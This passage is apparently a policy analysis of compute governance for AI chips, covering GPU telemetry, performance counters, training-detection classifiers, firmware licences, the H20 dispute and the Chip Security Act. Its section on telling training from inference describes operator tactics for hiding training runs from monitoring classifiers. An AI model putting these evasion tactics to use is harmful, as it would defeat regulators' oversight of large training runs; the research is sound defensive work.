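| Individual GPU programs | Inferred, unsigned | Direct if it intercepts launches, otherwise inferred; unsigned | Inferred, signed |
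| Interconnect traffic | Direct, unsigned | Direct, unsigned | Direct within one server, signed |
| Number of chips in a job | Inferred, unsigned | Inferred, unsigned | Inferred, signed |
| Time of day | Direct from the host's clock, unsigned | Direct from the host's clock, unsigned | Unavailable without a signed time from outside |
| Location | Inferred, unsigned | Inferred, unsigned | Inferred from a timed reply, signed |

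The firmware column shows what NVIDIA could build. Petrie and Aarne cite a description of the GSP as having full access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Using that access for governance would require new firmware, and the GSP is a small processor that already runs other tasks.

Full access to the GPU doesn't reveal who is using it. An agent can read the names of programs and user accounts from the operating system, but the firmware has only the information the host sends it. If the driver sent the GSP a message that "alice" had started a job, the GPU could sign that name, but the signature would prove only that the GPU had received it. Account names may not identify the customer either. When a cloud company rents out whole virtual machines, the host's software may show only a numbered machine, and the customer's name is in the company's billing records.

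A check on one server can't easily establish how many chips a job uses. An agent on a server with eight GPUs can see that all eight are exchanging data. But a job on 10,000 GPUs covers 1,250 such servers, and somebody has to compare readings from all of them to find the ones whose activity is synchronized. The software that assigns GPUs to jobs has a full list of the GPUs in each job, but the operator runs that software.

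Traffic between servers also passes through network cards outside the GPU. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a strong candidate for running checks because it is on the main path between servers, it can read the GPU's memory directly, and a company other than NVIDIA could make it.

### What performance counters add

The utilisation figure in ordinary telemetry is the share of time during which at least one program was running on the GPU. It doesn't show how hard the GPU was working, so a trivial program in an endless loop can produce a reading of 100%.

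Hardware performance counters fill this gap by recording events inside the GPU, such as instructions and memory accesses. The most useful counters for AI are probably those for the tensor cores, the GPU's dedicated units for matrix multiplication. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. Ansari mentions a related signal from a RAND analysis, the ratio of multiply-and-add operations to all instructions.

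An administrator can read these counters with profiling tools on the host, but Monfared and colleagues warn that a privileged host can also reset, forge or suppress them. Firmware could read the counters without going through the host, which would make the readings much more trustworthy if NVIDIA also prevented the host from resetting them.

Detailed profiling can slow jobs drastically. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that an earlier monitoring system added 1,200% to 5,300% to running time because it used a debugging tool to collect counters for each GPU program. At that rate, a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. A meter that only keeps a running total should add far less running time.

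When confidential-computing mode is fully on, NVIDIA disables all performance counters, because an attacker could use them to work out a customer's secrets. A separate developer mode allows profiling. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* also list profiling tools as unsupported in a protected mode for several GPUs. An operator could therefore stop a meter that depends on these counters from working by turning on a legitimate security feature. It isn't clear whether the GPU's own firmware can still read the counters in confidential-computing mode, and a regulator would need NVIDIA to answer that before relying on them.

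### Adding up a training run

An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it sustains 40% of that rate, in one day it does

$$989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations.}$$

Ten thousand H100s do $3.4 \times 10^{23}$ a day and reach the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$ in about 29 days.

The 40% has to come from performance counters or something equally detailed. The ordinary utilisation reading could be 100% throughout, and a regulator who multiplied the maximum rate by that figure would overestimate the total by a factor of 2.5. The estimate also depends on the number format. Petrie and Aarne put the H100's rate for 8-bit integers at $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second, twice the 16-bit rate, so a meter that used the 16-bit rate could miss half the operations in an 8-bit job.

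At the end of the 29 days, each GPU's meter reads about $10^{21}$, one ten-thousandth of the threshold. That reading doesn't show whether the GPU was part of a giant training run or ran only small jobs of its own that month.

The operator could most easily add up the readings, since it has them all and assigned the GPUs to jobs, but it could also leave some out. A cloud company could add them up for its customers, but a customer could split a run among three companies so that each records only a third of it. NVIDIA or a regulator could combine reports from several companies, provided that the GPUs signed them.

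Whoever adds up the signed readings needs a list of all the GPUs, or the operator can hide some. Each reading also needs a serial number or a nonce to prevent replays.

This information alone is enough for a regulator to clear small operators. A company with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their maximum rate would need about 293 days to reach the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, even if every GPU worked on the same model. If the company's total for the year is below the threshold, no run can have crossed it using only that year's computation on those GPUs.

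For larger operators, the regulator also has to assign the operations to particular runs. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference (running finished models) and 20% for training, but is using all of it to train one model. With 10,000 H100s, the developer would appear to need 146 days to reach the threshold but would actually reach it in 29. A developer could also describe one long run as several unrelated shorter ones.

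The proposed solution is to attach the count to the data. Suppose GPU A does 5 units of work and sends the result to GPU B, which does 3 more. B's result carries a tally of 8. If GPU C receives data from both A and B, adding their totals would give 13 and count A's work twice. The tally therefore has to list each GPU's contribution separately, as 5 for A and 3 for B, so C can combine the lists correctly.

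The operator could try to reset the tally by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne would either require an auditor to inspect any large import first or delay the import long enough to make the trick inconvenient. Small imports could pass freely, but the system would record how much unexplained data had come in.

This scheme must also protect the traffic between GPUs, or the operator could alter the tallies in transit. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest encrypted connections as a way to verify which chips are working together. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, would take about 3% of an H100's computing power. A full record of operations would be much harder to keep than a tally. They roughly estimate that each GPU would produce 10 kilobytes a second, so a cluster of 100,000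 would add a gigabyte to the record every second.

In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering that an operator can't falsify as "requires R&D", the same rating as hardware-enforced licensing. The assessment cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip companies to develop it and another four years for the new chips to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. Ansari chose the more cautious rating whenever sources disagreed. For domestic rules with cooperative operators, Ansari suggests starting with the counters that GPUs already have.

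### Telling training from inference

A regulator might not need an exact count if software could recognise training from its effects on the GPU. Ansari cites a classifier that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but notes that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Two experiments published later in 2026 ran such tests.

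Rahman and Tajdari used nine ordinary readings, taken once a second, covering utilisation, memory, power, temperature, clock speeds and traffic between the GPU and the host. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence agent already collects most of them. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU. The runs included training, inference and other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

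The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. With 30 seconds of readings, it distinguished training from everything else 98.2% of the time. It wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training. At that rate, a regulator checking 9,000 GPUs that were not training would get about 275 false alarms. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms, but the regulator would then miss more real training.

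Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their own classifier over five rounds, using 20 families of disguise. They slowed the GPU's clock, padded training with idle time, imitated cryptocurrency mining, and mixed a little training into a lot of inference. After each round they retrained the classifier on the new disguises. To test it on disguises it hadn't seen, they trained it on all but one and tested it on the one left out, which it caught 92.2% of the time on average.

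Disguises worked best when the evader had a copy of the classifier. One tactic ran four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that each window contained only two seconds of it. Another ran the classifier alongside the job and paused training whenever the estimated probability of training reached 30%. These tactics evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on some of these attacks, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of the others.

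Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of it in every disguise tested, partly because the GPUs have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. This is encouraging, since training large models takes many GPUs. But the largest test used eight GPUs in one server, and an operator with 10,000 has more ways to arrange the work.

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that physics gives the regulator an advantage. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running a finished model on it, because the GPU also has to work out how to adjust the model. However, the telemetry doesn't show how much text the GPU has processed, and an operator who trains on a third as much text uses about the same energy as honest inference. The argument therefore shows that an operator has to train more slowly to hide it, but doesn't show that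 the regulator will always notice.

All these results depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud company monitoring its tenants could use such a classifier now, because the tenants don't control the host. A regulator can't rely on readings from the cloud company, which controls the host. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements for that case: the readings must come from a source the operator can't alter, the GPU must sign them together with a nonce, and the regulator must be able to verify the software that classifies them. Only the first two have to involve the GPU's firmware, since the classifier could run on the regulator's own server.

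### Measuring from outside the server

The second experiment did not rely on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and sampled the signal 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

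Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, the step in which the GPU changes the model's weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic units do less work and the GPU's power use briefly dips.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which reduced the operator's training speed by between 28% and 69%. When they trained the classifier on three disguises and tested it on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases. The fourth case was low-rank adaptation (LoRA) mixed with inference. LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so its updates are very short. The classifier caught between 48% and 88% of the LoRA training, and adding a rule that detects the dip in power raised that to at least 98%.

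That last figure may be too optimistic, because the researchers designed the rule after finding this weakness. They also made sure every training recording contained at least one complete update. If an operator updated the weights only once a minute, about eleven in twelve five-second recordings would contain no update. Longer recordings would help, but the researchers didn't test them.

The method would be difficult to move into firmware with today's sensors. It worked almost as well at about 39,000 samples a second, but a GPU's own telemetry updates only tens of times a second. The probe would therefore have to be separate equipment that belongs to the regulator. Software on the host can't change the probe's readings, but someone has to install the probe, guard it and make sure it stays on the right cable, which would take a large inspection programme for 10,000 GPUs.

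Monfared and colleagues propose a cheaper way to test a GPU when neither it nor the host is trustworthy. The verifier sends a fresh task, such as a large matrix multiplication, and times the answer. A GPU that is busy training takes longer than an idle one. Another task tests whether data is in the GPU's own memory, which the GPU can reach faster than memory elsewhere.

These tests can suggest that a GPU is busy, but not what it is doing. An operator could also pass the task to an idle GPU of the same model in the next server, unless the busy GPU has to sign the answer. Monfared and colleagues present the measurements as indicators, not proof. The tasks also use power, and computing time that the operator could otherwise sell.

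### The privacy cost of seeing more

The readings in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment contain no model weights, training data or program code. Petrie and Aarne point out that a check with access to the GPU's memory could verify claims about a model's architecture, but the same memory holds the model's weights, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Few developers would let a foreign regulator or a competitor's government copy those weights.

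Even power readings can be sensitive if they are taken often enough. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. A regulator should therefore sample no more often than it needs to. One reading a second seems to be enough to recognise most training, and it reveals far less than 10 million readings a second.

Firmware has an advantage because it could analyse detailed data inside the GPU and send out only a signed total or a one-word answer. Petrie and Aarne recommend this kind of local checking for agreements between countries that don't trust each other. But it makes mistakes harder to resolve, because if the GPU wrongly reports training, the operator may have to reveal the real job to disprove the report. Petrie and Aarne suggest the operator could instead produce a harmless program that triggers the same false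 report.

A classifier inside the GPU would also let the operator practise evading it. The operator could adjust and retest a disguised training run until the GPU stopped reporting it, much like the evaders who had a copy of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. Keeping the classifier on the regulator's server would make this harder, but the GPU would then have to send out its readings.

A compromise is to record the GPU's memory now and inspect the records later. Petrie and Aarne describe a system in which the GPU stores hashes of its memory at random moments. The operator keeps the full copies and shows them only to an auditor, who can check them against the hashes for alterations. Regulators could wait to open the records until after an incident, or until the developer's secrets are less valuable. They could also run improved classifiers on old records, which might expose a disguise that earlier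 classifiers missed. However, skilled auditors may need so long to understand each record that the operator finishes training the model first.

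## Who controls the firmware, and who objects

The operator of a GPU server can read the source code of NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence agent and delete the agent, but can't do either with GPU firmware. A regulator wants a check that operators can't delete, but an owner who distrusts NVIDIA or the US government has good reason to worry about code they can't read or remove.

### Reading a check and removing it

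Being able to read a check and being able to remove it are separate properties:

| | The operator can remove it | The operator can't remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can read the source code | NVIDIA's agent and open kernel driver | Published firmware that still needs an official signature |
| Only the maker can read the source code | NVIDIA's closed GPU libraries | Today's GPU firmware |

Published firmware that still needs a signature would let owners see what a check does without letting them delete it. Publishing the source code wouldn't be enough, though, because NVIDIA could publish one program and sign another. Owners would need a reproducible build, which means that anyone who compiles the source code gets exactly the same file:

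1. NVIDIA publishes the firmware's source code, along with the compiler and settings it used.
2. Auditors in several countries read the code, compile it, and compare the result with the file NVIDIA signed.
3. An owner requests an attestation report from the GPU and compares its measurements with those of the audited file.

If everything matches, the GPU should be running the code that the auditors read. The owner still has to trust the parts of the GPU that make the measurements. A back door in the chip's read-only memory could go undetected through all three steps.

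Published code would also help operators who want to find a flaw in the check. NVIDIA could instead show the code to outside auditors under a confidentiality agreement. This would protect its trade secrets, but a customer in China would have to trust the auditors.

### The H20 dispute and NVIDIA's stand against kill switches

NVIDIA designed the H20, a Hopper GPU, for sale in China under US export limits. In July 2025, soon after the US government agreed to let sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. It published no evidence of a back door, and NVIDIA denied that any existed. Within weeks, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

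China may also have wanted to help its own chipmakers, so it's unclear from the dispute how much its officials feared a hidden control. Still, the dispute shows that a maker can lose sales over a check before the check exists. NVIDIA also had no easy way to prove its denial while its firmware was closed.

In August 2025, NVIDIA published a statement against back doors and kill switches, meaning controls that let someone else disable a chip. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that NVIDIA called for security through internal testing, independent validation and compliance with global standards. NVIDIA also rejected a comparison with "find my phone" features, because those are optional and the phone's user controls them. Fleet Intelligence fits this position well, because customers install the agent themselves and benefit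 from it.

NVIDIA's statement drew on the history of the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. The chip let agencies recover the encryption keys. A year later, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption.

NVIDIA's strongest argument is that someone else could use the switch. How serious this danger is depends on the design. If GPUs stop when they receive a signed "stop" command, a thief with the signing key could shut down every GPU that accepts that key. Under the 30-day rule, GPUs stop when approvals don't arrive, so a thief with the regulator's key could only approve more use. To stop the GPUs, an attacker would have to keep the regulator from issuing approvals for weeks, or get malicious firmware signed and installed.

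That addresses the worry about thieves but not the one about the regulator. A bank in Brazil might reasonably fear that the US government would refuse its approvals during a trade dispute. Reading every line of the firmware would not protect the bank, because the refusal would be a legitimate use of the check.

Some objections apply even to a check that only reports. Export Compliance Daily notes that technology policy experts had criticised location tracking over customers' privacy and the possibility that it could lead to more intrusive controls. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that badly calibrated rules could erode foreign trust in American chips.

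Supporters of tracking expect it to help exports. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the United States could export AI technology more aggressively if it were confident that chips reached their intended buyers. A foreign customer might accept a location check in return for more chips or a faster export licence, but would be much less likely to accept a check that can stop the GPUs.

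### The case for firmware licences now

Researchers such as Petrie want to start with firmware because replacing existing chips with new hardware would take years, and smugglers could keep collecting unprotected chips in the meantime. H100 owners already depend on closed firmware that only NVIDIA can sign, so NVIDIA could put unwanted code in their GPUs even without a licence check. But a licence check would give a regulator new power over how long a GPU runs, and owners could reasonably object to that even if they accept the existing firmware.

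NVIDIA's own products weaken any claim that a maker should never restrict a GPU after selling it. The company limited cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards, and its virtual GPUs slow down without a licence. NVIDIA could fairly reply that neither restriction let a government stop a customer's computers, but that objection is about who would control the licence and has little bearing on whether firmware is a suitable place for one.

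### The case for open, jointly governed hardware

Designers of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees want to change who controls the licence. Petrie and Aarne describe a separate processor that checks how the GPU is used, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Outsiders could audit the processor's design, and the parties to an agreement could jointly update its rules. China might accept such a check on its GPUs if the United States accepted the same one and neither country could change it alone.

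Joint control requires signatures from several parties. If there are $n$ key holders and an approval needs $k$ signatures, a thief needs $k$ keys, while $n-k+1$ holders can block an approval by refusing to sign. With five holders, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Holders who can block an approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | All 5 together |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | Any 3 together |
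| 5 of 5 | 5 | Any 1 alone |

Requiring all five signatures gives the best protection against theft, but a single government could then stop everyone's GPUs by refusing to sign. Requiring three of five seems a better balance. If each key had a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least three being stolen would be about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a single key. This assumes the thefts are independent. If all five holders bought the same flawed key-storage device, one attack might get all the keys.

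NVIDIA would still have final control over the firmware on existing GPUs. It could write firmware that requires three signatures for each approval, but it could also sign a later release that requires none. Attestation would reveal the new release to anyone who checked, but the GPU would still run it. To take this power away from NVIDIA, designers would have to build the requirement for several signatures into the part of the chip that verifies firmware, which probably means new chips.

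Requiring several signatures would also slow down urgent repairs. If someone discovers a serious flaw, NVIDIA can sign a fix the same day, but three governments may want a week to review it. The governments could let NVIDIA sign small security fixes alone, but someone would have to decide which fixes are small, and a fix could include a change to the governance check.

Petrie and Aarne's approach deals best with foreign customers' distrust, but it is the slowest of these proposals and requires governments to agree on rules and on who holds the keys. The United States could require a firmware licence for exported chips without other governments' agreement, though NVIDIA would have to write it.

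### Faulty checks that stop lawful users

A check in firmware can stop an honest operator's GPUs by mistake. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airlines. The update came from CrowdStrike through its normal channel, so verifying its origin didn't prevent the crashes.

Even rare faults matter in large training runs, because thousands of GPUs work in step. If a licence check wrongly stopped one GPU in a thousand each month, a company with 10,000 GPUs would lose only ten a month, but a job using all of them could be interrupted about once every three days.

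Regulators and makers can reduce this harm in several ways. NVIDIA could install a new release on 1% of GPUs first and wait a week before distributing it more widely. The firmware could warn the operator several days before it stops the GPU, leaving time to save work and contact the regulator. It could also slow the GPU before stopping it, although a synchronised job would then run at the speed of its slowest GPU. Spare licences help with network faults but not with a bug in the code that reads them.

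An override would be the most reliable way to protect honest operators from a faulty check, but also the most dangerous for the regulator. If an administrator could turn off the check with a local command, a smuggler could too. The override should therefore need its own signed approval, from an office staffed around the clock.

A mistake by an agent does much less harm. If the agent wrongly reports that a GPU has moved to Shenzhen, the operator gets a phone call, but the GPU keeps running.

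### Owners who decline the update

Setting a higher minimum firmware version in the factory prevents new GPUs from running older firmware that lacks a new check, but owners of GPUs already in use need a reason to install it. NVIDIA could refuse warranty repairs, technical support or new software to owners who can't show through attestation that they have updated.

A warranty condition would probably persuade many ordinary companies to comply. If 3% of GPUs failed each year, an owner of 10,000 without a warranty would have to replace about 300 a year at its own expense. The condition would do little about smuggled GPUs, because their owners can hardly send them to NVIDIA for repair. Independent workshops in Shenzhen were already repairing banned NVIDIA GPUs in 2025.

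Withholding new software would put more pressure on owners who want to run the latest AI programs. It would be a mistake to withhold security fixes, because that would leave hospitals and banks open to attack, and the owners it is meant to punish may be content with old software anyway.

A government could instead require the update by law, but another government could forbid it. If Washington ordered a cloud company in Shanghai to install a licence check and Beijing banned the update, the company would almost certainly obey Beijing. A legal requirement works better where the operator is under the regulator's jurisdiction or needs the regulator's approval for future purchases.

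Owners would also have more reason to resist updates if they knew that NVIDIA might use one to add a restriction, and they might delay security fixes as a result. NVIDIA could reduce this problem by announcing any governance check separately and publishing its code, so that owners wouldn't have to suspect every release.

### When the threat of losing future chips is enough

NVIDIA can discourage operators from removing an agent by refusing to sell more GPUs to those who do. This is the main threat behind its November 2026 requirement for neoclouds. Whether it deters an operator depends on how much the operator expects to earn from future GPUs.

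Suppose a neocloud can make an extra $10 million by selling 500 GPUs to a smuggler. It also plans to buy 20,000 more GPUs over the next few years, from which it expects a profit of $200 million. If NVIDIA would certainly cut it off after discovering the sale, the sale is a bad bet whenever the chance of discovery is above

$$\frac{\$10\text{ million}}{\$200\text{ million}} = 5\%.$$

Even a weak agent with occasional inspections might achieve that. But if the company expected only $5 million in profit from future GPUs, the sale would be profitable even if NVIDIA were certain to discover it. A shell company that plans to buy once and disappear has no future supply to lose.

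The threat is also weak against an operator who can buy through someone else. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang called the supply chain complicated because NVIDIA sells chips to computer companies, which assemble them into complete machines. Cutting off an operator therefore requires server makers and resellers to cooperate, and a reliable way to recognise the operator under a new name.

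NVIDIA can act only against customers it suspects. The Senate's inquiry into possible diversion now includes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. In written testimony, Huang said he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China and NVIDIA was still investigating. NVIDIA has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee to oversee export controls. More staff may help NVIDIA find suspicious buyers sooner.

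Carrying out the threat would also cost NVIDIA $600 million in revenue if it refused to sell 20,000 GPUs at $30,000 each, so it might prefer to accept a doubtful explanation for missing reports. A legal duty to report such gaps would make that harder. The US government can also bar a company from buying restricted American technology from any supplier, which is a more serious threat than losing NVIDIA alone.

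The threat of losing access to the next generation of GPUs may not deter a state that needs its existing ones for an urgent project, or a company that expects a single training run to be worth more than all its future purchases. Supply pressure also acts over months or years, so it can't stop a dangerous run that will finish next week. For these operators, a regulator would need a check that stops the GPU.

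For an established cloud company that buys every year, though, an agent backed by supply pressure may be good enough, especially if it carries signed reports from Blackwell GPUs. It also gives no one the power to stop the company's machines. NVIDIA could still use this pressure for its own benefit, for example against customers who also buy AMD's chips. A regulator could limit that by setting the conditions itself and letting customers appeal.

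### What the Chip Security Act would require

As of December 5, 2026, no US law requires a location check or usage licence on exported AI chips, but Congress is close to requiring some way to verify where those chips are. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act. The Senate version introduced in May 2025 defined a "chip security mechanism" as a physical security mechanism or one enabled by software, firmware or hardware, so an agent, a driver check and a firmware check could all qualify.

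The sponsors soon gave makers more time and flexibility. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July redraft, extended the deadline from 180 days to one year. It also required mechanisms to "secure" chips, whereas the earlier text required makers to outfit chips with them, so the new wording leaves more room for protection outside the chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on wtfvote.us, an unofficial vote tracker.

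The bill's House sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered a detailed text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists several acceptable mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
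- ping-based location checks that use a trusted server and secure software or firmware;
- other methods that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

The "attestations" in the text are statements by companies, not signatures from a GPU. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might be able to comply without new code if it could prove that it kept continuous and secure control of its chips.

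The amendment also limits its instructions to the Commerce Department, which would not have to require kill switches, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This is narrower than a ban on such requirements, because the same passage preserves the department's other enforcement powers. A firmware licence that stops an unapproved GPU would go well beyond what the text requires, although the text doesn't clearly forbid one.

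The main deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law:

| Deadline | What the Commerce Department has to do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| One year | Issue a final rule and require mechanisms on covered exports |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are necessary |

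The department would have up to two years after an assessment to require stronger mechanisms. If the bill became law this month, a stronger requirement based on the first assessment might not come until the end of 2030. The assessments would have to estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale. That estimate is useful because a cost of $1,000 per GPU deters far fewer people than a cost of $20,000.

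The requirements would cover data-centre chips when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country, but not chips in the United States. A GPU already installed in Kuala Lumpur would apparently not need a new mechanism unless it changed hands or left the country, so the problem of old firmware would remain. The department could waive the requirements to protect American competitiveness, but only after making several findings and giving Congress 30 days' notice.

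CSIS criticised an earlier draft for not specifying what would happen if users faked their telemetry. The June text partly addresses this. It allows, but does not oblige, the department to make companies report failed checks and evidence of tampering or spoofing under the final rule. Breaking the rules would violate US export law. The text also leaves the department to decide what counts as "secure" software, so its officials would make much of the choice between an agent and firmware.

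Inspections have a simpler gap. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. The June text has the same wording. The Commerce Department could fix this in its rules without waiting for Congress.

### Whether the measures are feasible

Industry opposed the bill on technical grounds. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, trade associations also wanted makers to validate the technology at global scale before the law took effect. The Fund calls this a catch-22 because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. It also says working prototypes already exist on H100s.

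Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gave a different account of NVIDIA's views in an interview with MIT Technology Review. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster said NVIDIA's representatives responded to the proposed measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

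Foster's account is limited evidence, because he supports the bill and was describing private conversations. But it fits NVIDIA's demonstration of location software in 2025 and its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad. Foster and the association could both be partly right, since NVIDIA can easily build a check that locates GPUs for an honest operator, but one that withstands a hostile operator on millions of GPUs is much harder.

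*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, a 2025 Reuters report on Foster's bill, cites two sources who said Google already tracks its in-house AI chips and others across its data centres. This is the easier half of the problem, because Google runs those data centres itself and has no reason to deceive its own tracking system.

### The defence bill in December 2026

The Chip Security Act's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two versions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

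Well before then, in July, China had objected to the plan to add three chip measures to the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Besides the Chip Security Act, the measures are the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment.

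Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first signalled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to add all three measures to the defense bill, and that Congress could release the combined text within days. The wording may differ from Huizenga's amendment, and both chambers still have to pass the bill before the president can sign it.

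Foster plans to go further with a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. NVIDIA's reported assurance concerned the Chip Security Act's location measures, not whether a licence could reliably stop a GPU. An operator-installed agent might satisfy the Chip Security Act, but a mandatory operating licence would need enforcement that the operator can't remove, and NVIDIA has publicly opposed such enforcement.
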